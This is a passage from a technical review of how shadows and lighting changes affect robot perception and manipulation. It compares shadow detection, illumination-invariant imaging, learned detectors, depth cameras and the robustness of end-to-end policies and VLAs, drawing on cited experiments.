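A point in shadow under one flash is usually lit by another, so the combined picture has almost no shadows. The camera and the scene must stay still for all nine exposures.

The simplest way to keep the arm's own shadow out of the picture is to take the picture before the arm enters the view, as Ngo's industrial arm did. The robot then works from a stored position and cannot correct it if the object rolls, a person moves the table or the gripper nudges a neighbouring part. A second picture after the grasp, with the arm out of the way again, at least shows whether the object has gone. Taking the picture in advance does not work for a policy that needs a new image for every movement, or for a wrist camera that guides the last few centimetres of the reach.

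### Detecting shadow pixels

If the robot has a picture of the empty table, it can test whether a darker pixel looks like the same table with less light on it. The method that Sanin and colleagues describe, which Cucchiara and colleagues developed, compares the current frame *F* with the background *B* in HSV. A pixel is shadow if

$$\beta_1 \le \frac{F_V}{B_V} \le \beta_2, \qquad F_S - B_S \le \tau_S, \qquad |F_H - B_H| \le \tau_H$$

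The lower limit β₁ excludes pixels that are too dark to be shadow, because some ambient light always reaches a shadowed surface. The operator tunes all four thresholds by trial and error.

If a pale wooden table has linear RGB values of (0.80, 0.68, 0.50) and a shadow cuts all the light to 40%, the brightness ratio is 0.40 and the hue stays at 36 degrees. Software that labels a pixel as shadow when its brightness ratio is between 0.3 and 0.9 and its hue is within 10 degrees of the table's will classify this shadow correctly. It will also keep a red block as an object, because the block's hue is near 0. But a dark brown block at (0.30, 0.25, 0.19) has a ratio of 0.38 and a hue of 33 degrees, so the software will delete it as shadow.

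The test also fails when the shadow changes colour. Under the warm lamp and window from the earlier example, the wood in shadow has values of (0.119, 0.162, 0.206) and a hue of 210 degrees, which is blue. The software reports the shadow as an object, and a colour rule for blue parts might select it too.

Sanin and colleagues compared this test with four alternatives on video from streets, offices and a shopping centre:

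| Method | What it uses | Average time per frame | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSV comparison | Brightness, hue and saturation | 9 ms | Noisy images; dark objects coloured like the background |
| Learned colour change | The colour change that shadows cause in this scene | 12 ms | Objects coloured like the background |
| Geometry | Direction of the object and its shadow | 13 ms | Several shadows, or a shadow in line with the object |
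| Texture in small patches | Fine pattern around each pixel | 212 ms | Smooth surfaces |
| Texture in whole regions | Direction of brightness changes | 22 ms | Can distort the object's outline |

The last method gave the best results on every video. It first uses colour to find regions that might be shadow, then checks whether the surface pattern is still visible. For example, a shadow darkens wood grain without moving it, while an object hides it. A plain white table has no pattern to check, so the method has to rely on colour. None of the videos showed a robot arm, and the processing times were measured on small images with an older processor.

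Learned shadow detectors work without a picture of the empty table. Hu and colleagues retrained eight of them on one collection of photographs, then tested them on photographs from that collection and from another. The most accurate, SDDNet, missed 6.4% of shadow pixels in the first collection and 10.0% in the second. FSDNet, a small network that runs in real time, missed 11.5% and 20.1%. A robot's table is unlikely to resemble either collection, so miss rates there will probably be at least as high as in the second.

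These detectors mark shadows on both the table and the object. A robot needs to discard the shaded parts of the table but keep the shaded parts of the object, so it needs another rule to tell them apart. The comparison with an empty table does this automatically, because a shaded yellow block does not look like shaded wood.

### Images that hide the shadow

Another approach is to convert the image into one in which shadows hardly appear. *Camera Calibration for Daylight Specular-Point Locus* gives the underlying principle. *Camera Calibration for Daylight Specular-Point Locus* (2017) shows that when a surface passes into shadow and the colour temperature of its light changes, the logarithms of its colour ratios move along a straight line. The direction of the line depends on the camera and not on the surface, so software can remove the change by ignoring that direction. One common formula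 is

$$L = \log G - \alpha \log B - (1-\alpha)\log R, \qquad \frac{1}{\lambda_G} = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_B} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda_R}$$

where the λ values are the wavelengths at which the three channels respond most strongly. Brightness cancels because the three weights add up to zero. The second equation chooses α so that a change of colour temperature cancels too. For peaks at 450, 540 and 610 nanometres, α is about 0.36. Maddern, Stewart and colleagues (2014), in *Illumination Invariant Imaging*, used a colour space of this kind on a self-driving car over 24 hours, with one parameter that they took from the image sensor's specifications.

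The derivation assumes that each channel responds to a very narrow band of wavelengths and that the light has a spectrum like a blackbody's, as *Illumination-Invariant Image from 4-Channel Images* (2020) explains. Sunlight and filament bulbs roughly meet the second condition, but the white LEDs and fluorescent tubes over most robot benches do not. The result is also a greyscale image in which different colours can look the same. With α at 0.36, an orange-brown part at (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) gets nearly the same value as a grey table, so the part disappears along with the shadow.

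On a fixed bench, an engineer can measure how the shadow changes each channel instead of assuming it. *Pixel-wise Orthogonal Decomposition for Color Illumination Invariant and Shadow-free Image* (2014) does this for sun and sky. If *K* is the ratio of lit to shaded light in each channel, then in linear values

$$\log R + \log G - \beta \log B, \qquad \beta = \frac{\log K_R + \log K_G}{\log K_B}$$

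is the same inside and outside the full shadow. For the warm lamp and the window, β is about 3.8. A 5% error in blue then changes the result as much as a 20% error in red, so noise in a dark blue channel can swamp it. The formula also fails in the penumbra. Where half the lamp is still visible, the result is off by as much as if red had risen by a third, which leaves a visible rim around the shadow.

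### Predicting the shadow from the arm's pose

If the lamp's position is known, the software can use the robot's joint angles to calculate where the robot's shadow should fall. It could then ignore that area or apply separate thresholds there. This works only if the model of the arm and the lamp is accurate.

In *Sharing the Spotlight*, Aryal, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately shadows could be predicted in a system that makes shadow pictures. Two SO-101 arms, the low-cost model that Cowling used, stood between a lamp and a wall. With positions from a tape measure, the overlap between predicted and photographed shadows was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then photographed 15 poses and used them to adjust five measurements of the set-up and an offset for each of the ten joints. This raised the overlap to 0.59, and on new poses it was between 0.44 and 0.65.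 A prediction that misses by a third of the shadow's width gives an overlap of 0.5.

They also simulated arms that had to move their shadow out of the way of a person's shadow while the true joint angles and lamp position differed from the model's. With errors similar to those of the real arms, 25 to 43% of first attempts looked clear in the model but were not. With joint errors alone, the figure was 17 to 30%. On the real arms, a camera checked the wall after each move, and the planner tried again with a wider margin if the shadow was still in the way. The model's prediction was false in 3 of 22 attempts, and retrying fixed all 3.

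A shadow on a table should be easier to predict than one on a distant wall. By the formula for *d*, a 30 mm error in the lamp's estimated position shifts the predicted shadow by 7.5 mm when the gripper is 200 mm above the table, but by only 0.6 mm when it is 20 mm above. The effect of joint errors does not shrink as the gripper descends. A 3-degree error at the shoulder of an arm reaching 400 mm moves the hand and its shadow by more than 20 mm, although an arm that inaccurate would miss many grasps anyway.

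A neural network can learn the relationship instead. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning to Communicate through Projected Visual Abstractions*, trained one on simulated shadows of a robot hand with 21 joints in random poses. On new simulated poses, the average error per pixel was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spotlight was fixed three metres away and its position was not an input to the network, so a different lamp position would require new training. Both projects predict shadows to make pictures with them, and neither tested whether the prediction helps a robot to grasp.

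### Using shadows as a measurement

The distance between a gripper and its shadow shrinks as the gripper descends, so a robot can use that distance to judge the gripper's height. Fitzpatrick and Torres-Jara (2004), in *The Power of the Dark Side*, built a robot that did this with a single camera. It swung its arm aside to photograph the background, then looked below the tip of the arm for the strongest change in brightness. Keeping the shadow at a constant distance held the arm at a constant height. Steering the tip and its shadow to the same target brought the arm into contact with the surface there.

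To predict the moment of contact, the robot fitted a straight line to the shrinking distance and calculated

$$t_c = \frac{Y_{\text{contact}} - Y_{\text{threshold}}}{\text{slope}}$$

The shadow merged with the arm when they were less than about 70 pixels apart, so 70 was the threshold. Over ten runs, the average slope was −19.6 pixels per second and the average distance at contact was 10.8 pixels, which gives a predicted time of 3.0 seconds from the threshold to contact. The ten predictions had a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds, but this reflects how steady the slope was, not how well the predictions matched actual contact. The touch sensor registered contact at distances from 44 to −41 pixels on the fitted line, or between 1.3 and 7.1 seconds after the threshold. Fitzpatrick and Torres-Jara attribute this variation to the touch sensor, and in two earlier runs the distances at contact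 agreed within a pixel.

The argument for using shadows is that they work where stereo vision, which measures depth by comparing images from two cameras, has trouble. Stereo becomes less accurate further from the camera and needs surface texture, which the shadow method doesn't. The shadow method is most accurate near the surface, where contact happens. It also worked with the arm's reflection in a mirror and in a bowl of water.

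Agrawal and colleagues used shadows to find the outlines of objects. Each of their eight flashes casts a thin shadow on the opposite side of an object. Dividing each picture by the combined one,

$$R_i(x) = \frac{D_i(x)}{D_{\max}(x)}$$

gives a value near 0 in shadow and near 1 elsewhere. A printed line or a change of paint is equally dark in all the pictures, so it cancels out. What remains are the edges where one surface stands in front of another. The robot matches these outlines to a computer model of the part to work out its position and orientation. The method copes with shiny parts and parts without texture, which defeat many other sensors. It fails on black backgrounds, where shadows hardly show, and on transparent objects and piles of shiny ones. A thin part can also produce false edges because its shadow separates from it.

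In both systems the robot controls the shadow, either by moving its arm or by switching its own lamps. An unplanned shadow from a ceiling lamp contains the same kind of information, but software needs some data about the lamp to interpret it.

### Learned policies under strong shadows

A shadow can make an end-to-end policy's images unlike those in training, even though the policy has no mask for the shadow to distort. *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest report of this. Its system, Dobb-E, learned household tasks from about 24 demonstrations per task. A person recorded these with a phone on a hand-held gripper, and an identical phone on the robot's wrist supplied the images when the robot did the task. Across 109 tasks in ten homes, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts.

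Time of day made little difference if the room had enough light. A strong shadow that was absent from the demonstrations could make the policy behave erratically. In one home, the robot failed to open an air fryer because of its own arm's shadow. The researchers switched on an overhead light to even out the illumination, and the failures stopped. In another home, the robot succeeded in all 10 attempts to pull a table despite strong shadows.

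The recording method may have made the arm's shadow a particular problem. The hand-held gripper looked the same as the robot's from the phone's position, but a person's arm casts a different shadow from a robot's. The policy also received distance measurements from the phone's laser scanner, which a shadow should hardly affect, so the air-fryer failure suggests that the policy also depended on the colour image. The table task may have been unaffected because a table is a larger target than a handle, but Shafiullah and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also do not say how many failures occurred under shadow, and the overhead lamp changed the brightness of the whole scene as well as the shadow.

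Few newer experiments isolate the robot's own shadow. Cowling dimmed the whole room, and Jin and colleagues' side lighting moved the arm's shadow but also changed highlights and shading. Mirrors are the closest comparison because they also add an image that moves with the arm. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of real-world attempts at four tasks without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with one lying on the table. Tests with ordinary panels instead of mirrors showed that collisions alone did not explain the drop, and some errors were consistent with the policy reaching for reflected objects. A shadow contains much less detail than a reflection, so its effect may be smaller. A similar experiment could measure that effect by changing only the arm's shadow while keeping the light on the object the same.

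## Replacing colour rules with learned detectors

A tinted lamp or a shadow can push an object out of its colour range, but the object usually keeps its outline, its printed label and its place on the table. A learned detector, which is a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the objects, can use all of these as well as colour. It therefore depends less on any one range of hues, which is the main reason to accept the extra work. Perera and colleagues, however, preferred a colour rule because it was faster and needed no training for each object.

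### How a detector finds an object

The first layers of the network apply filters, which compute weighted sums over small patches of the image. In many of these filters the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so they respond to differences between neighbouring pixels but hardly at all to uniform areas. Later layers combine the resulting edges into corners and textures, and then into larger parts such as the rim of a cup. The last layers output a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

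Edges often remain detectable under a change of light that makes a hue rule fail. Suppose the yellow surface from the earlier sections sits on a grey table with colour (0.40, 0.40, 0.40). The daylight that moved the surface's hue out of the yellow range also raises its blue value from 0.10 to 0.14 and the table's from 0.40 to 0.56, so the step in blue at the border grows from 0.30 to 0.42. A filter that detects this border then responds more strongly.

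The network is still sensitive to light. Clipping can erase an edge, and a hard shadow adds one that belongs to no object. If every lemon in the training images was bright yellow, the network has probably learned to rely on that colour. The software also still applies a fixed threshold, discarding boxes whose confidence is too low. With a threshold of 0.5, a cup whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in dim light disappears from the output as abruptly as a block does under a colour rule when its hue leaves the accepted range.

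Two related kinds of network output more than a bounding box. A segmenter outputs a mask, which a robot can use just as it would use a mask from a colour rule. A pose estimator outputs the object's position and orientation, usually by comparing the image with a 3D model. Researchers call this a 6D pose because position and orientation together take six numbers.

### Training on many kinds of light

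One way to make a network ignore the light is to vary the light during training while keeping the correct answer the same. If *s* is a scene, ℓ is a randomly chosen light and *y* is the correct answer for the scene, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average error *L*:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\ell}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\text{image}(s,\ell)),\;y(s)\big)\Big]$$

A cue that changes with ℓ predicts *y* poorly, so training gives it less weight. Domain randomisation, which Tobin, Fong and colleagues popularised in 2017, relies on this effect. They trained a detector only on simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm.

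Randomisation covers only what the designer chooses to vary. *Recovering Parametric Scenes from Very Few Time-of-Flight Pixels* (2025) estimates an object's pose from a few sensors that time the return of light pulses. Its training data was simulated with almost no room light, and accuracy fell when there was some. Accuracy also fell sharply on an object with black and white spots, another kind of variation the training data lacked.

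Too much variation in training can also make colours ambiguous. The yellow block under warm light in the first section had the same pixel values as an orange block under morning light. If training includes both lights, the same values appear with two different labels, and the network can tell the blocks apart only by their shape or by evidence of the light elsewhere in the image. For a task that depends on colour, the range of random tints should therefore match the lamps the robot will work under.

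Pretraining reduces this work for the builder. Most detectors start from weights trained on large collections, such as COCO, of everyday photographs from many cameras, rooms and times of day. The builder then fine-tunes the detector, continuing its training on images of the objects the robot will handle.

In *Real-World Industrial Deployment of Vision–Based Robotic Manipulation in the Beverage Industry*, Daneshvar (2026) fine-tuned YOLOv8 for a bartending robot on 900 of 1,000 images of paper and plastic cups. The images came from the robot's real workspace, in five set-ups that differed in lighting, viewpoint or layout. Daneshvar labelled five images in each batch of about 100 by hand, let an AI tool label the rest and corrected its mistakes. A network with 11 million weights scored 0.941 on a strict measure of box accuracy and took 5.4 milliseconds per image. One with 44 million weights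 scored slightly lower, at 0.928, probably because 900 images were too few for its size.

The robot picked and placed 125 of 135 cups, or 92.6% (the thesis gives 93.33%). Daneshvar both built and tested the system, and did not separate the results by lighting. The results show that fine-tuning was enough for this workspace, but not how much the light could change before the detector failed. Daneshvar lists lighting variation as a remaining weakness.

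### Comparisons with colour-based software

Two studies of the same pen-assembly line in Switzerland allow a rough comparison. The older one, *Development of Machine Vision System for Pen Parts Identification* by Mohammadi Bagheri, van de Venn and Mosaddegh, used colour to identify the parts. Identical silver caps appeared in different colours as the light changed, and silver and gold overlapped in colour. To reduce these problems, the researchers placed the parts on a clear plate above a diffuse backlight, cut the exposure time from 300 to 80 milliseconds and put a bar of ten reference colours beside the parts. The software evened out the brightness, separated touching parts, grouped the parts by colour and matched each group to the bar.

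In *Robust Component Detection for Flexible Manufacturing*, Daneshmand (2025) used Mask R-CNN, a network that outputs a box and a mask for each object. Daneshmand trained it on only eight labelled images, which showed 87 parts, and tested it on 102 images in four lighting conditions: intense, dark, frontlit and backlit. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of real parts that the network found. Each range runs from the worst of the four conditions to the best.

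| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Colour grouping, caps | 97.8–99.5% | 89.3–94.1% |
| Colour grouping, tubes | 93.8–96.3% | 75.7–89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN, all parts | 93.8–97.3% | 88.7–93.2% |

The learned method did about as well as the colour method did on caps, and its results varied less than the colour method's results on tubes, where recall was lowest in dark or cloudy conditions. But the two studies used different images and lights, and the colour system's test was harder because a wrong colour label counted as an error. Daneshmand describes the network as a significant improvement over traditional methods but does not measure the improvement, and these figures do not support that claim. The network did need less hardware, because it worked without a backlight or colour bar. It was probably also faster, since the colour software took two to three seconds per image on a laptop.

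Daneshmand's abstract gives an accuracy of 95%, which is close to the result under the best lighting, while the average was 93.4%. Accuracy was 95.1% with light from the front and 91.5% with light from behind. Each figure is based on roughly 310 parts, so chance could explain much of the difference. The paper also gives a miss rate of 20% at the end of training, about twice the rate in the tests, and does not explain the discrepancy.

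*Sensing-based Robustness Challenges in Agricultural Robotic Harvesting* (Beldek, Sariyildiz and colleagues, 2025) compares a hue rule with a pretrained YOLOv8 on the same scenes. The team laid six apples and six oranges on a metal grid in ten patterns, with and without background clutter. Indoors, without clutter, both methods found every fruit. Outdoors, the hue rule could no longer outline the fruit properly, so the team continued with YOLOv8 alone. It found 89.2% of the fruit in the shade of trees and 69.2% in direct sun.

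Detection rates varied widely around the average. In direct sun, YOLOv8 found 88% of the oranges with clutter around them but only 35% without it. Beldek and colleagues do not explain the difference. Position errors were largest in the shade, although detection was better there than in the sun. They averaged 4.5 and 4.6 mm along the two axes indoors, 5.2 and 12.5 mm in the sun, and 7.0 and 16.6 mm in the shade. Moving the camera and grid outdoors may have caused part of the increase. Either way, a high detection rate does not show that the boxes are accurate enough for a grasp.

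The clearest comparison of speed comes from a small humanoid robot without a graphics processor. Pottier and Lau (2025), in *A Modular Object Detection System for Humanoid Robots Using YOLO*, replaced its colour-based software with YOLOv9, fine-tuned on at most 150 images per class. They tested both in three sports events, first with the robot standing still and then with it moving:

| Event | Colour: correct | YOLOv9: correct | Colour: frames/s | YOLOv9: frames/s |
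|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, still | 91.7% | 91.6% | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Basketball, moving | 50.9% | 83.7% | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| Archery, still | 96.6% | 92.2% | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Archery, moving | 93.3% | 90.1% | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Line and arrows, still | 50.8% | 91.7% | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Line and arrows, moving | 55.5% | 39.8% | 8.5 | 5.9 |

YOLOv9 did much better than the colour software on the ball, whose shading changed as the robot moved. Pottier and Lau attribute the colour software's errors on the ball to uneven light. The colour software did slightly better on the archery target. The 91.7% figure for the arrows is too high, because YOLOv9 often detected an arrow but confused left with right. Pottier and Lau did not vary the light separately from the robot's movement, so the table cannot show how much of each change was due to light. The slower frame rate matters when objects move. An object travelling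 at 100 mm per second covers 15 mm between frames at 6.7 frames per second, and 8 mm at 12.3.

Colour rules and learned detectors can both produce errors that a program doesn't notice. A program can easily check for the empty mask that a colour rule returns when it finds nothing. But after a change of light, Pottier and Lau's colour software merged background objects with the ball, producing a mask that was wrong but not empty. A detector's mistakes are harder to catch with simple limits on size and shape, because its output is a tidy box with a label and a score even when it is wrong. In tests by Beldek and colleagues, YOLOv8 boxed a shadow as an object and labelled some oranges as apples and some apples as sports balls.

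Many robots combine colour rules with learned detectors. When the colour rule runs first, the network can recognise only the objects that the rule has selected. If the rule selects 60% of the objects, a network that recognises 95% of those can find no more than 57% overall. *Playing Soccer without Colors in the SPL* (2018) describes a robot football team with this problem. The team's neural classifier tolerated changes in lighting, but the colour-based step that chose image regions for it did not. The team replaced that step with a search for high contrast along vertical lines and gave the classifier greyscale images, which also made it faster.

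*Robotic Arm-Based Spectral Sensing for Strawberry Positioning and Non-Destructive Sweetness Measurement* (2026) first uses YOLO to find each strawberry, then applies a hue rule with a minimum saturation to mark the red pixels inside its bounding box. A red object elsewhere on the bench therefore cannot misdirect the gripper, but a strong shadow or highlight on the fruit can still distort the mask and move its centre.

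### Masks from foundation models

The newest segmenters need no training images of the robot's own objects. Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, can find an object from a written description. *VLBiMan* (Zhou and Jia, 2025) describes a pair of robot arms that learn a task from one demonstration. The system uses two foundation models, Florence-2 and SAM2, to turn a phrase such as "marker pen" into a mask. A stereo camera measures the distance, and the software shifts and rotates the demonstrated grasp to fit the object's new position.

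For long objects such as pens and spoons, the software also needs a direction, which it calculates from the spread of points along the outline of the mask. If μ₂₀ and μ₀₂ are the variances of the points' horizontal and vertical positions and μ₁₁ is their covariance, the angle of the long axis is

$$\theta = \tfrac12\arctan\frac{2\mu_{11}}{\mu_{20}-\mu_{02}}$$

when the object lies closer to horizontal than to vertical.

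Zhou and Jia tested six two-handed tasks, such as capping a pen and pouring water, under uneven light that cast shadows on the objects. A person also moved the objects during the approach. Their system's success rate fell from 70.0% in normal light to 67.5% with familiar objects, and from 59.2% to 55.8% with new ones. The strongest competing system, which they had improved by supplying correct initial grasps, fell from 37.5% to 25.0% with familiar objects and from 25.0% to 13.3% with new ones.

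Each figure under uneven light comes from 120 attempts. If the figures for normal light do too, the drop for familiar objects is three attempts, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 14 percentage points to a gain of about 9. The result fits a small effect of light but does not rule out a moderate one. Zhou and Jia were also testing their own system and give no measurements of the light.

Zhou and Jia credit the masks for this stability because a black-and-white mask does not change with lighting. That is true only after the segmenter has computed the mask, which it must do from an image that contains the shadow. If the mask of a pen 120 pixels long and 8 wide also included a shadow patch of 40 × 20 pixels beside one end, the formula would turn the gripper by about 7 degrees. Zhou and Jia did not score the masks themselves, but they did show that the choice of segmenter matters. With an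 older pair of models, success on new objects fell from 59.2% to 35.8%, though that test did not involve uneven light.

### Object pose under different lights

Pose estimators need more detail than detectors, because a small error in an object's apparent shape can cause a large error in its estimated angle. Several datasets record the same objects under more than one light. Two, TUD-L and TYO-L, belong to BOP, the standard benchmark for object pose. *SenseShift6D* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists eight lighting conditions in TUD-L, and three conditions at four exposure levels each in IPD, a dataset of industrial parts. Other well-known datasets, such as T-LESS and YCB-V, have only one lighting condition. A single score for a whole dataset averages over its lighting conditions, so a high score on TUD-L can hide one condition in which the estimator often fails.

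Automatic exposure also hides part of the effect in TUD-L, as it did in Cowling's experiment. Han and colleagues therefore varied the camera settings as well as the lamps. In a room with black curtains, they photographed six household objects at five brightness levels, 13 exposure times and nine gains, and recorded depth in four modes. The lamps stayed at about 6,500 K, so the tests don't cover changes in the colour of the light.

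Han and colleagues scored each pose estimator from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more accurate poses. GigaPose, a pretrained estimator for objects it has not seen before, scored 58.9 at baseline. When they picked the best exposure and gain knowing the correct answer, its score rose to 69.7, and when they also picked the best depth mode, it rose to 78.9. For a tube of Pringles, the score rose from 21.9 to 69.0. The network and the object were the same each time, so the whole improvement came from the camera settings.

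A real robot cannot choose settings this way because it does not know the correct answer. A practical method looked for consistent results instead, but it brought only limited gains. Estimators trained on the same six objects were also sensitive to light and settings. Han and colleagues argue that altering ordinary images in software cannot fully reproduce these effects, because real cameras add uneven colour shifts, clipping and noise. A builder who needs accurate poses should therefore record some test images with the robot's own camera, in the brightest and dimmest light the robot will work in.

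### Depth cameras

A depth camera measures how far away each point is, so a robot can find an object by its height above the table and ignore its colour. Many models project infrared light, which people cannot see. Some time how long the light takes to return. Others, such as Intel's RealSense D435, use stereo vision with two lenses and project a pattern to give plain surfaces some texture. If the lenses are a distance *b* apart, the focal length is *f* pixels and a point appears shifted by *d* pixels between the two images, its distance is

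$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}, \qquad \Delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{f\,b}\,\Delta d$$

With *b* at 50 mm and *f* at 640 pixels, a matching error of 0.1 pixels causes a depth error of about 1 mm at a distance of 600 mm and 4.5 mm at 1,200 mm. Han and colleagues found that measurements from their camera's most accurate mode differed from the true shape of their objects by 2.3 mm on average, excluding errors above 50 mm.

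Shadows like those that misled background subtraction hardly affect depth measurements, because they darken the table without raising it. Daneshvar used depth on the bartending robot to check whether a delivery spot was free. The software stores the average depth of each empty spot and reports an object when the current average differs by more than 10 mm in at least three of the last five frames. This method detected hands and phones, which the cup detector had not learned to recognise. It almost always detected height differences above 30 mm, but between 10 and 30 mm up to 20% of its decisions were wrong. Averaging over the whole spot also hides small objects. An object 80 mm tall that covers a tenth of the spot changes the average by only 8 mm.

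A depth camera that emits its own light can work in a dark room. In *ArtReg* (2025), a robot that combined depth data with touch pushed objects to a goal with the ceiling lights off and only a computer screen lit. The average error was 3.0 cm for single objects and 3.7 cm for jointed ones, over 20 trials each. Touch helped the robot notice a wrong approach and start again, so depth data alone does not explain these results. Learned policies can also use depth. The policy in *HoMMI* (2026), which uses a stereo point cloud, completed a laundry task in 15 of 16 attempts between 810 and 4,300 lux.

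Sunlight is harder to handle because it contains a lot of infrared, which can mask the projected light. Halogen lamps cause the same problem, but white LEDs emit very little infrared. *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) measured false alarms from small sensors that time returning light. Moderate changes in room light had no effect, but a bright halogen lamp sharply increased false alarms. The paper calls the method impractical for a robot that moves from indoors into sunlight. A stereo camera can still match natural texture in sunlight, but it then depends again on how the surface looks.

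Shiny and transparent parts cause errors in any light. Polished metal reflects the projected pattern away from the camera or reflects other objects into view. Clear plastic lets much of the light through, so the camera may measure the table behind a cup instead of the cup. Daneshvar names transparent cups as an unsolved problem. The robot succeeded with 38 of 45 plastic cups and 42 of 45 paper ones. However, it grasped all 45 martini cups, which were also transparent but had a stable base. Some of the plastic-cup failures came from the colour-image detector and some from small errors in position.

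Depth also cannot replace colour when colour defines the task. A yellow block and an orange block of the same size produce the same depth image, as do a ripe and an unripe strawberry of the same shape. A robot that sorts them can use depth to find each object and keep table shadows out of the mask, but it must judge their colour from the colour image. It therefore still needs steady lamps, a grey card in view or a patch of the same material for comparison.

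## Which failures remain in end-to-end policies and VLAs

An end-to-end policy can still fail when the light changes. It has no colour range, mask or bounding box to go wrong, but it works from the same pixels as the other designs and learned to interpret them from demonstrations under particular lighting. In experiments with changed light, some policies fail almost every time and others hardly ever.

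### How a lighting change reaches the gripper

A policy's image encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers *z*, called features. The rest of the network combines these with the joint positions *q* (and, in a VLA, the instruction) and outputs a movement *a* = π(*z*, *q*). For the gripper to close on the cube, the features together must encode the cube's position, though no single feature has to represent it.

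A change of light shifts the features by Δ*z*. For small shifts, the movement changes by about

$$\Delta a \approx \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z}\,\Delta z$$

Training reduces a policy's errors only for features like those in the demonstrations. If every demonstration was recorded under the same light, the policy was not trained to ignore changes in lighting, so a change can shift where the arm aims even though the target object has not moved.

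Diffusion Policy's usual encoder gives a concrete example. Each of its feature channels is a map *A*(*x*) of how strongly a learned pattern matches the image at each place *x*. The encoder reduces the map to one point, an average position weighted towards the strongest matches:

$$\hat x = \frac{\sum_x x\,e^{A(x)}}{\sum_x e^{A(x)}}$$

Suppose the match is 6 at a cube 100 mm along the table, 2 at the edge of a shadow at 180 mm, and very low elsewhere. The weights are about 403 and 7, so the point lies at 101 mm. If weaker light lowers the match at the cube to 4 and a harder shadow raises the match at the shadow's edge to 3, the weights become 55 and 20. The point moves to 122 mm, where there is neither a cube nor a shadow edge. A real policy combines many such points, so one bad channel does not alone decide the movement.

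The policy receives new images during the reach, so it can correct random errors, but an error caused by steady light tends to point the same way in every image and does not average out. Many policies also move the arm for a while between images. In *MambaAct* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026), policies on a real arm predicted 50 actions from each set of images and executed 30 of them, at 30 per second, before predicting again. A shadow that crosses the table as the camera takes the picture can therefore affect a full second of movement.

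### Cube stacking under altered lamps

Jin and colleagues measured this shift in aim in the cube-stacking test introduced in the first section. They trained a Diffusion Policy on the task from scratch under a single light. The table gives the share of 20 rollouts in which the policy placed each cube, with the average grasp error in brackets.

| Light | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
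| As in training | 0.80 (12 mm) | 0.70 (13 mm) | 0.70 (6 mm) |
| Half the blue | 0.80 (16 mm) | 0.40 (22 mm) | 0.40 (13 mm) |
| Half the light from the right | 0.55 (27 mm) | 0.30 (27 mm) | 0.10 (15 mm) |
| Half the intensity | 0.50 (25 mm) | 0.25 (19 mm) | 0.20 (16 mm) |

The robot stacks red first, then green, then blue. The success rates never rise from one cube to the next, which suggests that a failure with one cube also counts as a failure for the later ones. If so, the policy placed the green cube in 14 of the 16 rollouts that got past the red one under the training light, and in 8 of 16, 6 of 11 and 5 of 10 under the three altered lights. Under those altered lights, where the average error on the green cube was about 2 cm or more, the policy therefore failed in roughly half the attempts that reached it.

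The training light in this test was purple, with the lamps at full red and full blue and no green. A green cube reflects little red or blue light, so it must already have been dark in the training images. This may be why halving the blue hurt performance most on the green cube and left the success rate for the red one unchanged. The purple light and the low light level of 95 lux also make the test less like an ordinary room.

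Halving the light intensity did far more harm in Jin and colleagues' experiment than an elevenfold drop did in Cowling's, where automatic exposure compensated. Jin and colleagues set exposure and white balance using a colour chart before each recording session. If these settings stayed fixed during the rollouts, the policy's input images showed the full drop in brightness.

With only 20 rollouts per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.11 for the drop from 14 green cubes to 8, 0.03 for the drop to 6, and 0.01 for the drop to 5. Jin and colleagues also warn that differences in the cubes' starting positions may have influenced the results. A change of colour caused the most consistent loss across their three tasks, but the smallest loss in stacking. The policy completed 8 of 20 stacks with less blue, compared with 2 when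 the light from the right was weaker.

### Simulated light changes and the wrist camera

Larger samples come from simulation. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. Their lighting changes covered the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether the robot and objects cast shadows. They generated about 2,000 lighting variants for the first analysis, then filtered and rebalanced them into a final benchmark with 1,142. Scores from the two sets differ, so they should not be mixed:

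| Policy | Wrist camera | Unchanged light | Changed light, first analysis | Changed light, final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No | 76.5% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| WorldVLA | No | 79.1% | 29.4% | 43.7% |
| Nora | No | 87.9% | 31.0% | 45.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only | No | 95.3% | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| π0 | Yes | 94.2% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.1% | 85.8% | 88.7% |

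To find out why some policies lost so little performance, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. When the images from every camera were black, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were not just replaying memorised movements. When only the external camera's images were black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. They conclude that the wrist camera provides close-range information about shape and contact that changes little with the light, while lighting changes mainly affect the external view.

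The black frames show that the wrist image alone is enough for many attempts, but not that it is stable when the light changes. Comparing the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which share a design, gives better evidence on stability. In the first analysis, the version with a wrist camera lost 11 points and the one without lost 27. Fei and colleagues trained the version without a wrist camera themselves, so some of the gap may come from training.

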